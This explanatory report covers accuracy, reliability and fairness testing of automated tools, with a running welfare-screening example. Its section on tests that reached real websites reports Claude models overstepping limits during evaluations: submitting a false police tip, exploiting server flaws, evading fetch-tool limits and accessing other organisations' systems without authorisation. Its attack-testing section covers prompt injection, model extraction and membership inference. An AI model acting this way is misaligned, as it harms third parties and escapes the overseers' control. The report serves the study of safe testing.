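Because human grading is slow, developers often have another language model do it. An automated grader is a classifier, so it has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, and testers can measure both on a sample that people have graded. Suppose the grader catches 80% of defective summaries and wrongly marks 10% of sound ones. If 100 out of 1,000 summaries are defective, it will mark 80 of those and 90 sound ones, or 17% of the total. Testers can recover the true defect rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the marked share and dividing the result by the difference between the grader's two rates: (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 10%.

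The correction works only while the grader's two rates stay the same, and they may change with the style of the text. Automated graders often give higher marks to longer answers and to text from models like themselves. If the supplier switches to a model that writes longer summaries, the marks may rise even if the summaries are no better. The city should therefore have people grade a new sample after each change of model. They should also check some of the summaries that the automated grader passed, because any defects it missed will be in those.

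Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed answers, are even cheaper. They help a buyer narrow down a list of models but are weak evidence of how a model will perform in a particular use. Published questions may also be in a model's training data, which is leakage on a large scale. Mukundan and colleagues add that an average benchmark score guarantees nothing about open-ended conversations unless someone can justify assuming that future conversations will resemble the test. They want the evidence tied to stated tasks, populations, languages, interfaces and model versions. An average may also hide what NIST calls "pockets of failures" with serious consequences. To test the summaries, the city should sample its own files and deliberately include difficult ones, such as those with irregular earnings or documents in several languages.

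Testing a model alone also leaves out its users. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026), described by Mukundan and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Some users left out important details, some models misinterpreted users' input, and users did not always follow good advice. A test of the welfare summaries should therefore include caseworkers. The city could give some caseworkers a file with its summary and others the file alone, then compare how often each group correctly identifies a serious error.

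## Reliability: does it keep working across repeats, conditions and attacks

An accuracy figure usually comes from running a system once, on one set of files, under one set of conditions. Checking reliability requires four more tests, because a system can handle one kind of change and fail under another.

| Test | Procedure | Measure | How an unreliable system can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input repeated | Run identical files several times, on different days and servers | Share of files whose result changes | The software returns a stored answer instead of working out a new one |
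| Harmless change of input | Rewrite each file without changing its meaning | Share of files whose result changes | Testers compare only the totals, so lost and gained flags cancel out |
| Changed conditions | Run files from another period, or simulate a shock | Fall in sensitivity and precision | The simulated shock is milder than the real one |
| Deliberate attack | Give skilled testers a goal, a time limit and realistic access | Share of attempts that succeed | Testers try only the attacks the supplier already knows |

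Suppose the city runs its welfare tool twice on the same 10,000 applications. The tool flags 1,250 each time, but only 1,200 applications are on both lists. Its sensitivity and precision could be identical in the two runs, yet 100 applicants are on one list and not the other, and chance decides whether they face an investigation. Testers therefore have to compare the results for each application. A repeat test also cannot show whether an answer is right. Robodebt's averaging, for example, would have produced the same unlawful debt every time.

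For the second test, staff might reorder the documents in a file, write dates in another format or translate a letter. Someone who knows the benefit rules has to decide which changes are harmless. Adding €1 to a household's income is harmless in most files, but not in one where it takes the household over the limit.

### How many clean trials are enough

Some failures, such as the software freezing a payment that no caseworker had decided to freeze, are so serious that the city needs to know they almost never happen. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

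After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 of the city's applications a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly ten wrongly frozen payments a year. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000. The city would then need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, and it should decide before the test whether to allow the extra trials. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will fail at least once in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

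Trials alone cannot show that the most dangerous failures are rare enough. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by observation would take about 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft. Manufacturers therefore also have to use evidence from the design, such as the failure rates of components and their backups.

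The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of the same file may not be. Running one file 3,000 times shows almost nothing about how the system handles other files. If testers run 300 files ten times each, and every file gives the same result on all ten runs, they have only 300 independent trials, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the runs of each file have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent trials. Testers who have seen no failures cannot estimate this correlation from their results, so it is safer to use the number of files as n.

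Trials can also share conditions that hide a fault. If all 3,000 take place in the same week, they can miss a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year. The rule also applies only to the mix of cases tested. Trials without failures on salaried applicants do not show a limit on the failure rate for casual workers.

### Models that score alike and then diverge

Models that score equally well on an ordinary test can behave differently when conditions change. Developers usually choose a model by its score on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Many models can achieve the same score, and which one the developer gets may depend on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used at the start of training. Researchers call this underspecification, because the developer's data and procedure do not determine how the model will behave outside the test.

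D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random starting point. On the standard test, accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the models looked interchangeable. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to about 20%, and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. These larger differences between models came from the random starting point, and the standard test did not reveal them.

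The city could ask the supplier to train ten versions of the tool from different starting points. Suppose each version finds about 60% of serious errors, but any two agree on only 900 of their 1,250 flags. The other 350 people on each list would be investigated partly because of the starting point. The council would have a reason to ask for a simpler model, or to have caseworkers treat a flag as weaker evidence when the versions disagree on it. The supplier could also run all ten versions on applications from just after a change in the benefit rules and keep the one that performs best, but the city would then need fresh files to test it.

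### Drift and past shocks

Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in the relationship between those cases and the outcome it predicts. The welfare tool's cases would change if more self-employed people began to apply. If a new rule made a previously lawful claim an error, the relationship would change even though the applications looked the same. NIST lists drift as one reason to reassess regularly whether an organisation's measures are still appropriate.

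Drift can happen within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the output of Epic's first sepsis model in the weeks before and after the pandemic reached those hospitals. Nobody had changed the software, but daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker and severe COVID-19 can lead to sepsis, but nurses and doctors had to respond to more than twice as many alerts per patient.

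A city can use its past files to estimate, before deployment, how drift will affect the tool. The supplier trains the tool on files up to the end of one year, then measures its sensitivity on each later quarter. If sensitivity falls below the city's threshold after five quarters, the test results stay valid for about a year, which helps the city decide when to retest after release. This works only for quarters in which staff examined a random sample of files, because missing labels otherwise distort the trend. The share of applications flagged is easier to track, but it can stay at 12.5% while the tool flags different people and catches fewer errors.

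A stress test uses a sudden change instead of a gradual one. Suppose a recession doubles applications to 20,000, and most of the newcomers have simple, honest claims, so only 3% of all applications contain a serious error. If the tool's sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same, it would correctly flag 360 applications and wrongly flag 1,940. Precision would fall from 24% to 16%. Caseworkers who can investigate 1,250 files would face 2,300 flags, and the city would need a rule for choosing among them. This calculation requires no new data, and it reveals a problem in the procedures around the software. A fuller test would also replay real files from a past shock, because the tool's two rates would probably change.

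Past shocks are a good source of stress-test scenarios, but future shocks can be worse. US regulators used a stress test based on a regional housing slump of the 1980s to set the capital that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold. Both companies were still meeting the requirement a few months before the government took control of them in September 2008, in a rescue that cost more than $180 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the scenario's fall in house prices was too mild and that the regulator had never updated the model used to estimate losses from falling prices. A city that replays the pandemic months should therefore add at least one scenario worse than anything on record, and re-estimate the figures behind its scenarios whenever it runs them again.

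### Language models and agents

Reliability is harder to test in language models because the same request can produce a different answer each time. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks words, but some variation remains even at zero. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how busy the server is, can change one word and then everything after it.

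The consequences are greater for an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or a database. The city might use one to request missing payslips and update applicants' files. If it handles 90% of files correctly and its failures are independent, it will handle eight in a row correctly only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

However, agents with the same 90% average success rate can behave very differently. The table compares two such agents when testers run every task eight times. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

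| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with at least one success in eight runs | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Tasks with eight successes in eight runs | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

A supplier can make Agent A look better by reporting the second row, or Agent B by reporting the third. Succeeding at least once is of little use to the city unless someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Agent B is perfectly consistent, which makes it easier to manage because staff can learn which files to keep away from it, but it also fails the same applicants every time.

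Outcome consistency, the measure in the last row, comes from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, they double the success rate, subtract one and square the result, which gives 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They then average over all tasks. With only a few runs, the measure somewhat overstates consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average after five runs, instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

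It is one of twelve measures in their study, which covers four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general problems that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and cancellations. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions and received five rewordings of each instruction. The researchers also made tools fail with a probability of 20% and, separately, changed the names and formats of the data.

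Over those two years, reliability improved only slightly even though the models became much more accurate. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some repeat attempts. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a problem.

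Most models performed well when tools failed or data formats changed, but several did noticeably worse with reworded instructions. This matters for public services, where applicants phrase the same request in different ways. The robustness measure may understate the problem because it divides the success rate after a change by the rate before it. An agent that solves 30 out of 100 tasks before the rewording and a different 30 afterwards gets a perfect score.

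Calibration, one aspect of predictability, improved noticeably in recent models. The models also got better at giving successes higher confidence than failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. This ability would help staff decide which results to check.

The study could use only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. By the 3/n rule, an agent that broke no rules on 26 tasks could still break them on up to about 11% of similar tasks, and running each task five times would not lower that figure by much. The study is also limited by its use of a single software setup for each set of tasks and its reliance on a language model to judge safety violations.

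The safety score used by Rabanser and colleagues shows why a buyer should examine the data behind such figures. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation, such as putting a file in the wrong folder, on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a severe violation, such as deleting the archive, on 1%. Because averaging can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate hard limit.

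*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further and has no overall score. It recommends setting a minimum for each measure before the runs begin, and recording how often the agent recovers from a fault and how long it takes to return to a safe state. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that a run should count as a success only if it leaves the records correct and has no side effects. By that definition, an agent that obtains the missing payslip but overwrites the applicant's address has failed. Testers would miss this if they checked only the final message, so they need to examine every step and check the database afterwards.

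The minimums should be stricter when the agent acts on its own output than when a person does. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant, since a person checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. The city could let the agent draft requests for payslips long before letting it send them.

### Tests that reached real websites

Testing an agent can itself do harm, because the agent has to act on something during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes how Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorted the actions into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or a fee to reach data, and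 using link shorteners to evade a page-fetching tool's limits.

In one evaluation, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The test instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

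Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic said the real-world impact of all the cases was minimal. In Philadelphia, though, no safeguard in the test had stopped the tip, and it failed to reach investigators because it was marked as spam.

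Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip was a different kind of fault. Anthropic thinks Claude was probably just producing example content, as the task asked. A longer list of prohibitions would have covered this tip but perhaps not the next unforeseen action. Using a copy of the website or blocking all outgoing submissions would have made the tip impossible whatever the model did.

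More serious incidents had occurred earlier in the year, in tests of hacking skill. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose. The model took actions outside the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026), so a single run would most likely have shown nothing wrong.

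The search for such cases also shows why counting trials can give an unreliable failure rate. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, or about 1 per 47,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, where a fourth incident later came to light. All four occurred in evaluations that one partner had built and shared a cause, so the number of transcripts gives little idea of how often a wrongly connected model would break into something. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out, and found no other case as severe.

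After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tools that blocked all the described cases when it tried them. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only cases that Anthropic already knew about. Offline tests are also less realistic, since a copied website will not have all the faults and surprises of a real one. A sensible test of the city's agent would use copies of the city's forms, invented applicants, email that is never delivered, and a member of staff who watches the log and can stop the run.

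### Attacks as tests

Tests of harmless variation and accidental faults do not cover deliberate attacks. The 3/n rule does not apply to attack tests, because an attacker searches for a case that works and then repeats it, rather than drawing cases at random. A thousand failed attempts by an unskilled tester are therefore weak evidence of security. The report should state how skilled the attackers were, how long they had and what they could see. Koshiyama and colleagues arrange such tests by the access they require. Someone who can only query a model can try to fool it, but some other tests require access to its inputs, true outcomes or internal details.

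Testing with altered inputs shows whether someone can change the result without changing the facts that should determine it. For the welfare tool, testers would take correctly flagged applications, change only what an applicant controls and the city does not verify, such as the wording of an explanation, and count how many flags disappear while the serious error remains. Losing 120 of the 300 correct flags would reduce the tool's sensitivity from 60% to 36% if every applicant knew the trick. The actual fall would be smaller because most errors are not attempts to deceive, but the applicants who avoided a flag this way would be the dishonest ones, whom the council presumably most wants to find. Language models may also treat text in an applicant's document as an instruction, so testers should check whether any such text can change a summary or make an agent act.

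Membership inference is an attempt to work out from a model's output whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A successful attack would reveal that the person had once applied for welfare, and perhaps that the city had investigated them. Testers give the attacker equal numbers of records that were and were not used in training, and the attacker guesses which are which. Random guessing scores 50%, but an average close to that can hide a serious leak. Suppose there are 1,000 records of each kind, and the attacker identifies 20 of the training records with certainty and guesses at the rest. The overall score is only 50.5%, even though 20 people have lost their privacy. Testers should therefore measure the share of training records the attacker can identify while making almost no false identifications. People with unusual circumstances are often the most exposed, because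 a model is more likely to have memorised their records.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model by sending it many inputs and learning from its outputs. A successful copy exposes the supplier's trade secrets. It also lets an attacker test applications on the copy, unobserved, until they find one that the real tool will not flag. The usual measure is how often the copy agrees with the original on new cases, for a given number of queries. This figure needs a baseline, because a model that never flagged anyone would agree with the welfare tool on the 87.5% of applications that the tool leaves unflagged. Testers should report agreement on flagged applications separately.

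Limiting the number of queries slows extraction, and Koshiyama and colleagues list it among the protections for a system in use. The limit has to cover every route to the model. An applicant who submits one form a year can learn very little, but if a public website used the same model to tell people whether their claim looked complete, anyone could query it as often as they liked.

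## Fairness: how outcomes and errors fall across groups

The accuracy and reliability figures for the welfare tool cover all 10,000 applicants together, so they can be good overall even if one group bears far more than its share of the mistakes. Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, which might differ in ethnic origin, first language or disability.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
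| Applications with a serious error | 350 (4.4%) | 150 (7.5%) |
| Flagged | 800 (10%) | 450 (22.5%) |
| Correctly flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongly flagged | 600 | 350 |
| Precision | 25% | 22% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 67% |
| False-positive rate | 7.8% | 18.9% |

The supplier could call the tool fair because a flag is almost as likely to be right in group B as in group A. A claimants' organisation could call it unfair because, among people whose applications contain no serious error, those in group B are 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those in group A. Both calculations are correct, but the two sides disagree about which rate should be equal across the groups.

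### The main measures and who defends them

Most fairness measures require some probability to be the same in every group. In the table, P(flag given group) means the share of a group's applicants whom the tool flags.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Moral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | P(flag given group) | Groups should share a burden or an opportunity in proportion to their size |
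| Error rates | P(flag given no serious error and group), and P(no flag given serious error and group) | People in the same true situation should run the same risk of a mistake |
| Precision | P(serious error given flag and group) | A flag should be equally strong evidence against anyone |
| Calibration | P(serious error given score and group), for every score | A score should mean the same thing whoever receives it |

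Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, describes a dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, which involved three of these measures. The news organisation ProPublica criticised the score's error rates because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk score as White defendants who did not reoffend. The developer, Northpointe, replied that precision was equal for the two groups, and the academics Flores and colleagues replied that the score was calibrated. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that all three claims were right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had equal precision at cut-offs of 4 or higher on its ten-point scale, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cut-offs.

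A score can be calibrated across groups without having equal precision, and vice versa. If most flagged people in one group score just above the cut-off and most in another score far above it, precision will differ even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why people care about calibration and equal error rates. Without calibration, a caseworker who knew applicants' groups would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. When error rates are unequal, blameless members of one group get consistently higher scores than blameless members of another.

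Equal selection rates have more support in hiring and university admissions, where selection shares out opportunities. Chouldechova considers equal rates hard to justify for predicting reoffending, because they do not depend on who reoffends. The city could equalise its flag rates by investigating 1,000 more people from group A at random, which would help nobody in group B.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) compares individuals instead of groups, and requires that similar people receive similar treatment. For a flag, the condition is |P(flag for x) − P(flag for y)| ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different applicants x and y are in the respects that matter for the decision. Two applicants who are almost identical in those respects must therefore have almost the same chance of being flagged. Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide whether, for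 example, a cleaner with irregular shifts and a clerk on the same annual income are similar applicants, and most of the moral disagreement reappears in that decision.

### The four-fifths rule and the choice of outcome

The best-known numerical threshold for fairness comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted guidelines on tests and other selection procedures. Under the current text (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate of the group with the highest rate.

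The guidelines do not cover welfare investigations, but the city could borrow the rule. The favourable outcome is not being flagged, which happens to 90% of group A and 77.5% of group B. The ratio is 0.86, so the tool passes. But the tool flags group B 2.25 times as often as group A (22.5% against 10%). If the city compared flag rates instead, the ratio would be 0.44 and the tool would fail.

The rule is weak when the unfavourable outcome is uncommon. A tool that flagged 1% of one group and 20% of another would still pass, because the ratio of the unflagged shares (80% to 99%) is 0.81.

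The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which would exclude 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other White people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large sample and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be excluded. By the same reasoning, the welfare tool's ratio of 0.86 would not rule out adverse impact.

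The rule can also raise false alarms. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of ten women, the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would reverse the result. The EEOC therefore calls four-fifths a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, not a definition of discrimination. New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools use the same kind of ratio. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for these audits.

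Fairness also depends on what a flag leads to. If caseworkers used flags to offer people help with their forms, a flag would be a benefit, and group A would have the stronger complaint, because the tool finds 57% of group A's serious errors and 67% of group B's. If caseworkers have investigated group B more closely for years, its recorded error rate of 7.5% may partly reflect that scrutiny, which would distort every measure in the table except selection rates. The American health algorithm had a similar problem with its choice of outcome, as it was fair when judged by cost and unfair when judged by illness.

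### Why the measures conflict

The share of a group's applications that contain a serious error is its base rate, p. Chouldechova shows that the base rate and the tool's performance in each group obey one equation:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

Sensitivity and the base rate determine the number of correct flags. Precision determines the number of wrong flags per correct flag, which is 3 in group A and 3.5 in group B. The false-positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of applications without a serious error. So two groups with the same precision and sensitivity but different base rates must have different false-positive rates.

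The equation can also show how much of a gap the base rates explain. Group B's false-positive rate is 2.41 times group A's. The difference in base rates accounts for a factor of 1.77, group B's lower precision for 1.17 and its higher sensitivity for another 1.17, so a supplier would be wrong to blame the whole gap on base rates.

The next table compares the tool with three hypothetical ones, giving the figure for group A first. Each hypothetical tool finds 60% of the serious errors in each group.

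| | Tool as tested | Equal precision | Equal false-positive rates | Equal flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number flagged | 800 and 450 | 875 and 375 | 975 and 275 | 1,000 and 250 |
| Correctly flagged | 200 and 100 | 210 and 90 | 210 and 90 | 210 and 90 |
| Share flagged | 10% and 22.5% | 10.9% and 18.8% | 12.2% and 13.8% | 12.5% and 12.5% |
| Precision | 25% and 22% | 24% and 24% | 22% and 33% | 21% and 36% |
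| False-positive rate | 7.8% and 18.9% | 8.7% and 15.4% | 10% and 10% | 10.3% and 8.6% |

All four tools flag 1,250 applications and are right about 300 of them, so their overall accuracy is identical. The imaginary tools might be impossible to build, because the supplier may lack data that separate sound from unsound applications in group B well enough. A developer can often equalise error rates by giving each group its own cut-off, but this treats applicants with the same score differently because of their group, which may be direct discrimination.

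Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the predicted property, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not have it. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals that group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of applications with a serious error and y the average score of the rest. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p).

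The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But the right side is 0.046 for group A and 0.081 for group B. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to caseworkers who rate applications by hand. The city should therefore break down the caseworkers' results by group too before it treats a gap as a reason to reject the tool.

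### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that exact equality is an unreasonable demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy the supposedly incompatible measures if small differences are acceptable, and reports finding such models in experiments on five real datasets. In the city's case, a tool that flagged 925 people in group A, 212 of them correctly, and 325 in group B, 88 correctly, would have the same totals as before. Its precision, sensitivity and false-positive rate would each differ between the groups by less than five percentage points.

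This is compatible with the theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The city's base rates are only about three percentage points apart. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, so precision and sensitivity of 60% for both groups would give false-positive rates of about 42% and 26%. A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose when the rates are low. In the example of 925 and 325 flags, sound applicants in group B would still be 1.4 times as likely to face an investigation.

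Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that equal precision deserves less weight because it concerns what an official should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how the official acts. She considers the ratio of false positives to false negatives more informative. The welfare tool makes four wrong flags for every missed error in group A and seven in group B, which suggests that the interests of sound applicants count for less in group B.

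Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a group's error rates depend on who else is in the group. If 1,000 more people from group B applied with obviously sound claims and the tool flagged none of them, its false-positive rate for the group would fall from 18.9% to 12.3%, although it would treat everyone else the same. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of bias, but the 350 people in group B whom the tool wrongly flags still bear the burden of those errors.

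In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) recommends looking beyond the model to the inequality that produced the different base rates and to how the decision affects people. Chouldechova's analysis of penalties helps show why this can work. When a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty, blameless members of two groups differ in their average penalty by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. If a flag delays a payment by 20 days, sound applicants lose an average of 1.6 days in group A and 3.8 in group B. If the city cut the delay to two days, the difference would shrink from 2.2 days to about 0.2 without any change to the model. And if many of group B's errors came from a form available in only one language, translating it could bring the base rates closer together.

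Even with these remedies, the council still has to choose which measure to prioritise. As long as being investigated is a serious burden, the council has good reason to give false-positive rates the most weight, and it should set the largest acceptable gap between groups before the test.

### Language models that screen job applicants

Testers can change only the name on a document to check whether software treats similar people alike. Researchers have used this method on language models that assess job applicants.

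*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models that rank documents by how well they match a query. The study used more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, and varied the names on the CVs to suggest Black or White men or women. The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in only 11.1%. These percentages count comparisons with a statistically significant difference, so they do not measure how much a name lowers someone's chance of an interview.

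In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, the differences would change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Whether a gap of that size passes the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. Hiring rates of 20% and 17% give a ratio of 0.85, which passes, while rates of 5% and 2% give 0.4, which fails.

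In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed language models' hiring bias in a test with few details. The bias returned when the test included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5%.

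The studies' results differ even on which groups the models favour, probably because the studies used different models, prompts and tasks. All the models are now more than a year old. An employer therefore cannot infer from these results how its own system will behave, and should test the exact version, prompt and cut-off it plans to use.

Human review may not correct an algorithm's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When a simulated AI favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time.

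The city could test the language model that summarises flagged files by changing the names in them. But this would miss indirect effects. For example, a hiring model that marks down career breaks could disadvantage women even if it gives the same score whatever name is on the CV.

### Choosing groups and finding group data

Someone has to decide which groups to compare. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* that developers and researchers should not make such choices alone, because they can miss problems that depend on the setting, and because some criteria are mutually exclusive and need negotiation. The city could invite claimants, welfare advisers and caseworkers to a meeting before the test. Advisers might know, for example, that people with irregular shifts, a group that no equality law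 lists, have trouble with the income form. The participants could also look at the table of four tools and say which distribution of mistakes they find easiest to defend.

Checking fairness separately by race and by sex can miss harm to subgroups such as Black women. The 1979 EEOC guidance does not require subgroup comparisons, on the assumption that a neutral procedure that is fair by race and by sex is unlikely to harm these subgroups. But if a tool flags 10% of the men and 20% of the women in one ethnic group, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women in another, the flag rate is 15% for both sexes and both ethnic groups when all four subgroups are the same size. The hiring studies' results for Black men are a real example of a disadvantage that separate averages for race and sex can hide.

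Many organisations do not hold the data for these comparisons, and official collection may shrink. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports that US employers and other bodies file on the make-up of their workforce by race and sex. The most reliable way to get the data is to ask people for it, explain why, and keep the answers where neither the tool nor the caseworkers can access them. Applicants who fear an investigation may decline, so the city should check whether the tool is more likely to flag those who decline than those who answer.

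Analysts can also estimate group membership from surnames and neighbourhoods. The usual method takes the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, multiplies it by the share of that group who live in the neighbourhood, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Mistakes in these estimates distort the comparison. If the method places 400 members of each group in the other one, and those mistakes are unrelated to flags, the flag rates appear to be 10.6% and 20%, and group B seems to be flagged 1.9 times as often as group A instead of 2.25 times.

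The distortion can also raise the apparent ratio. If the tool flags 20% of the 400 people from group A who live in group B's neighbourhoods, and 10% of the 400 from group B who live in group A's, the apparent ratio rises to 2.6. The city can estimate the size and direction of the distortion by asking a random sample of applicants for their actual group. Even good estimates of group membership are suitable only for comparing groups, and nobody should attach them to an individual's file.

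### Small groups and chance differences

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose the city knew the true status of all 10,000 applications and treated them as a sample of future ones. Chance could hardly explain the gap in false-positive rates. A gap in precision as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 27% of the time, so there is little evidence that precision really differs. For sensitivity, the probability is just under 5%, which would usually count as significant. But the city is testing three measures, and the sensitivity result does not meet the stricter limit of 1.7%, which is the usual 5% divided by three.

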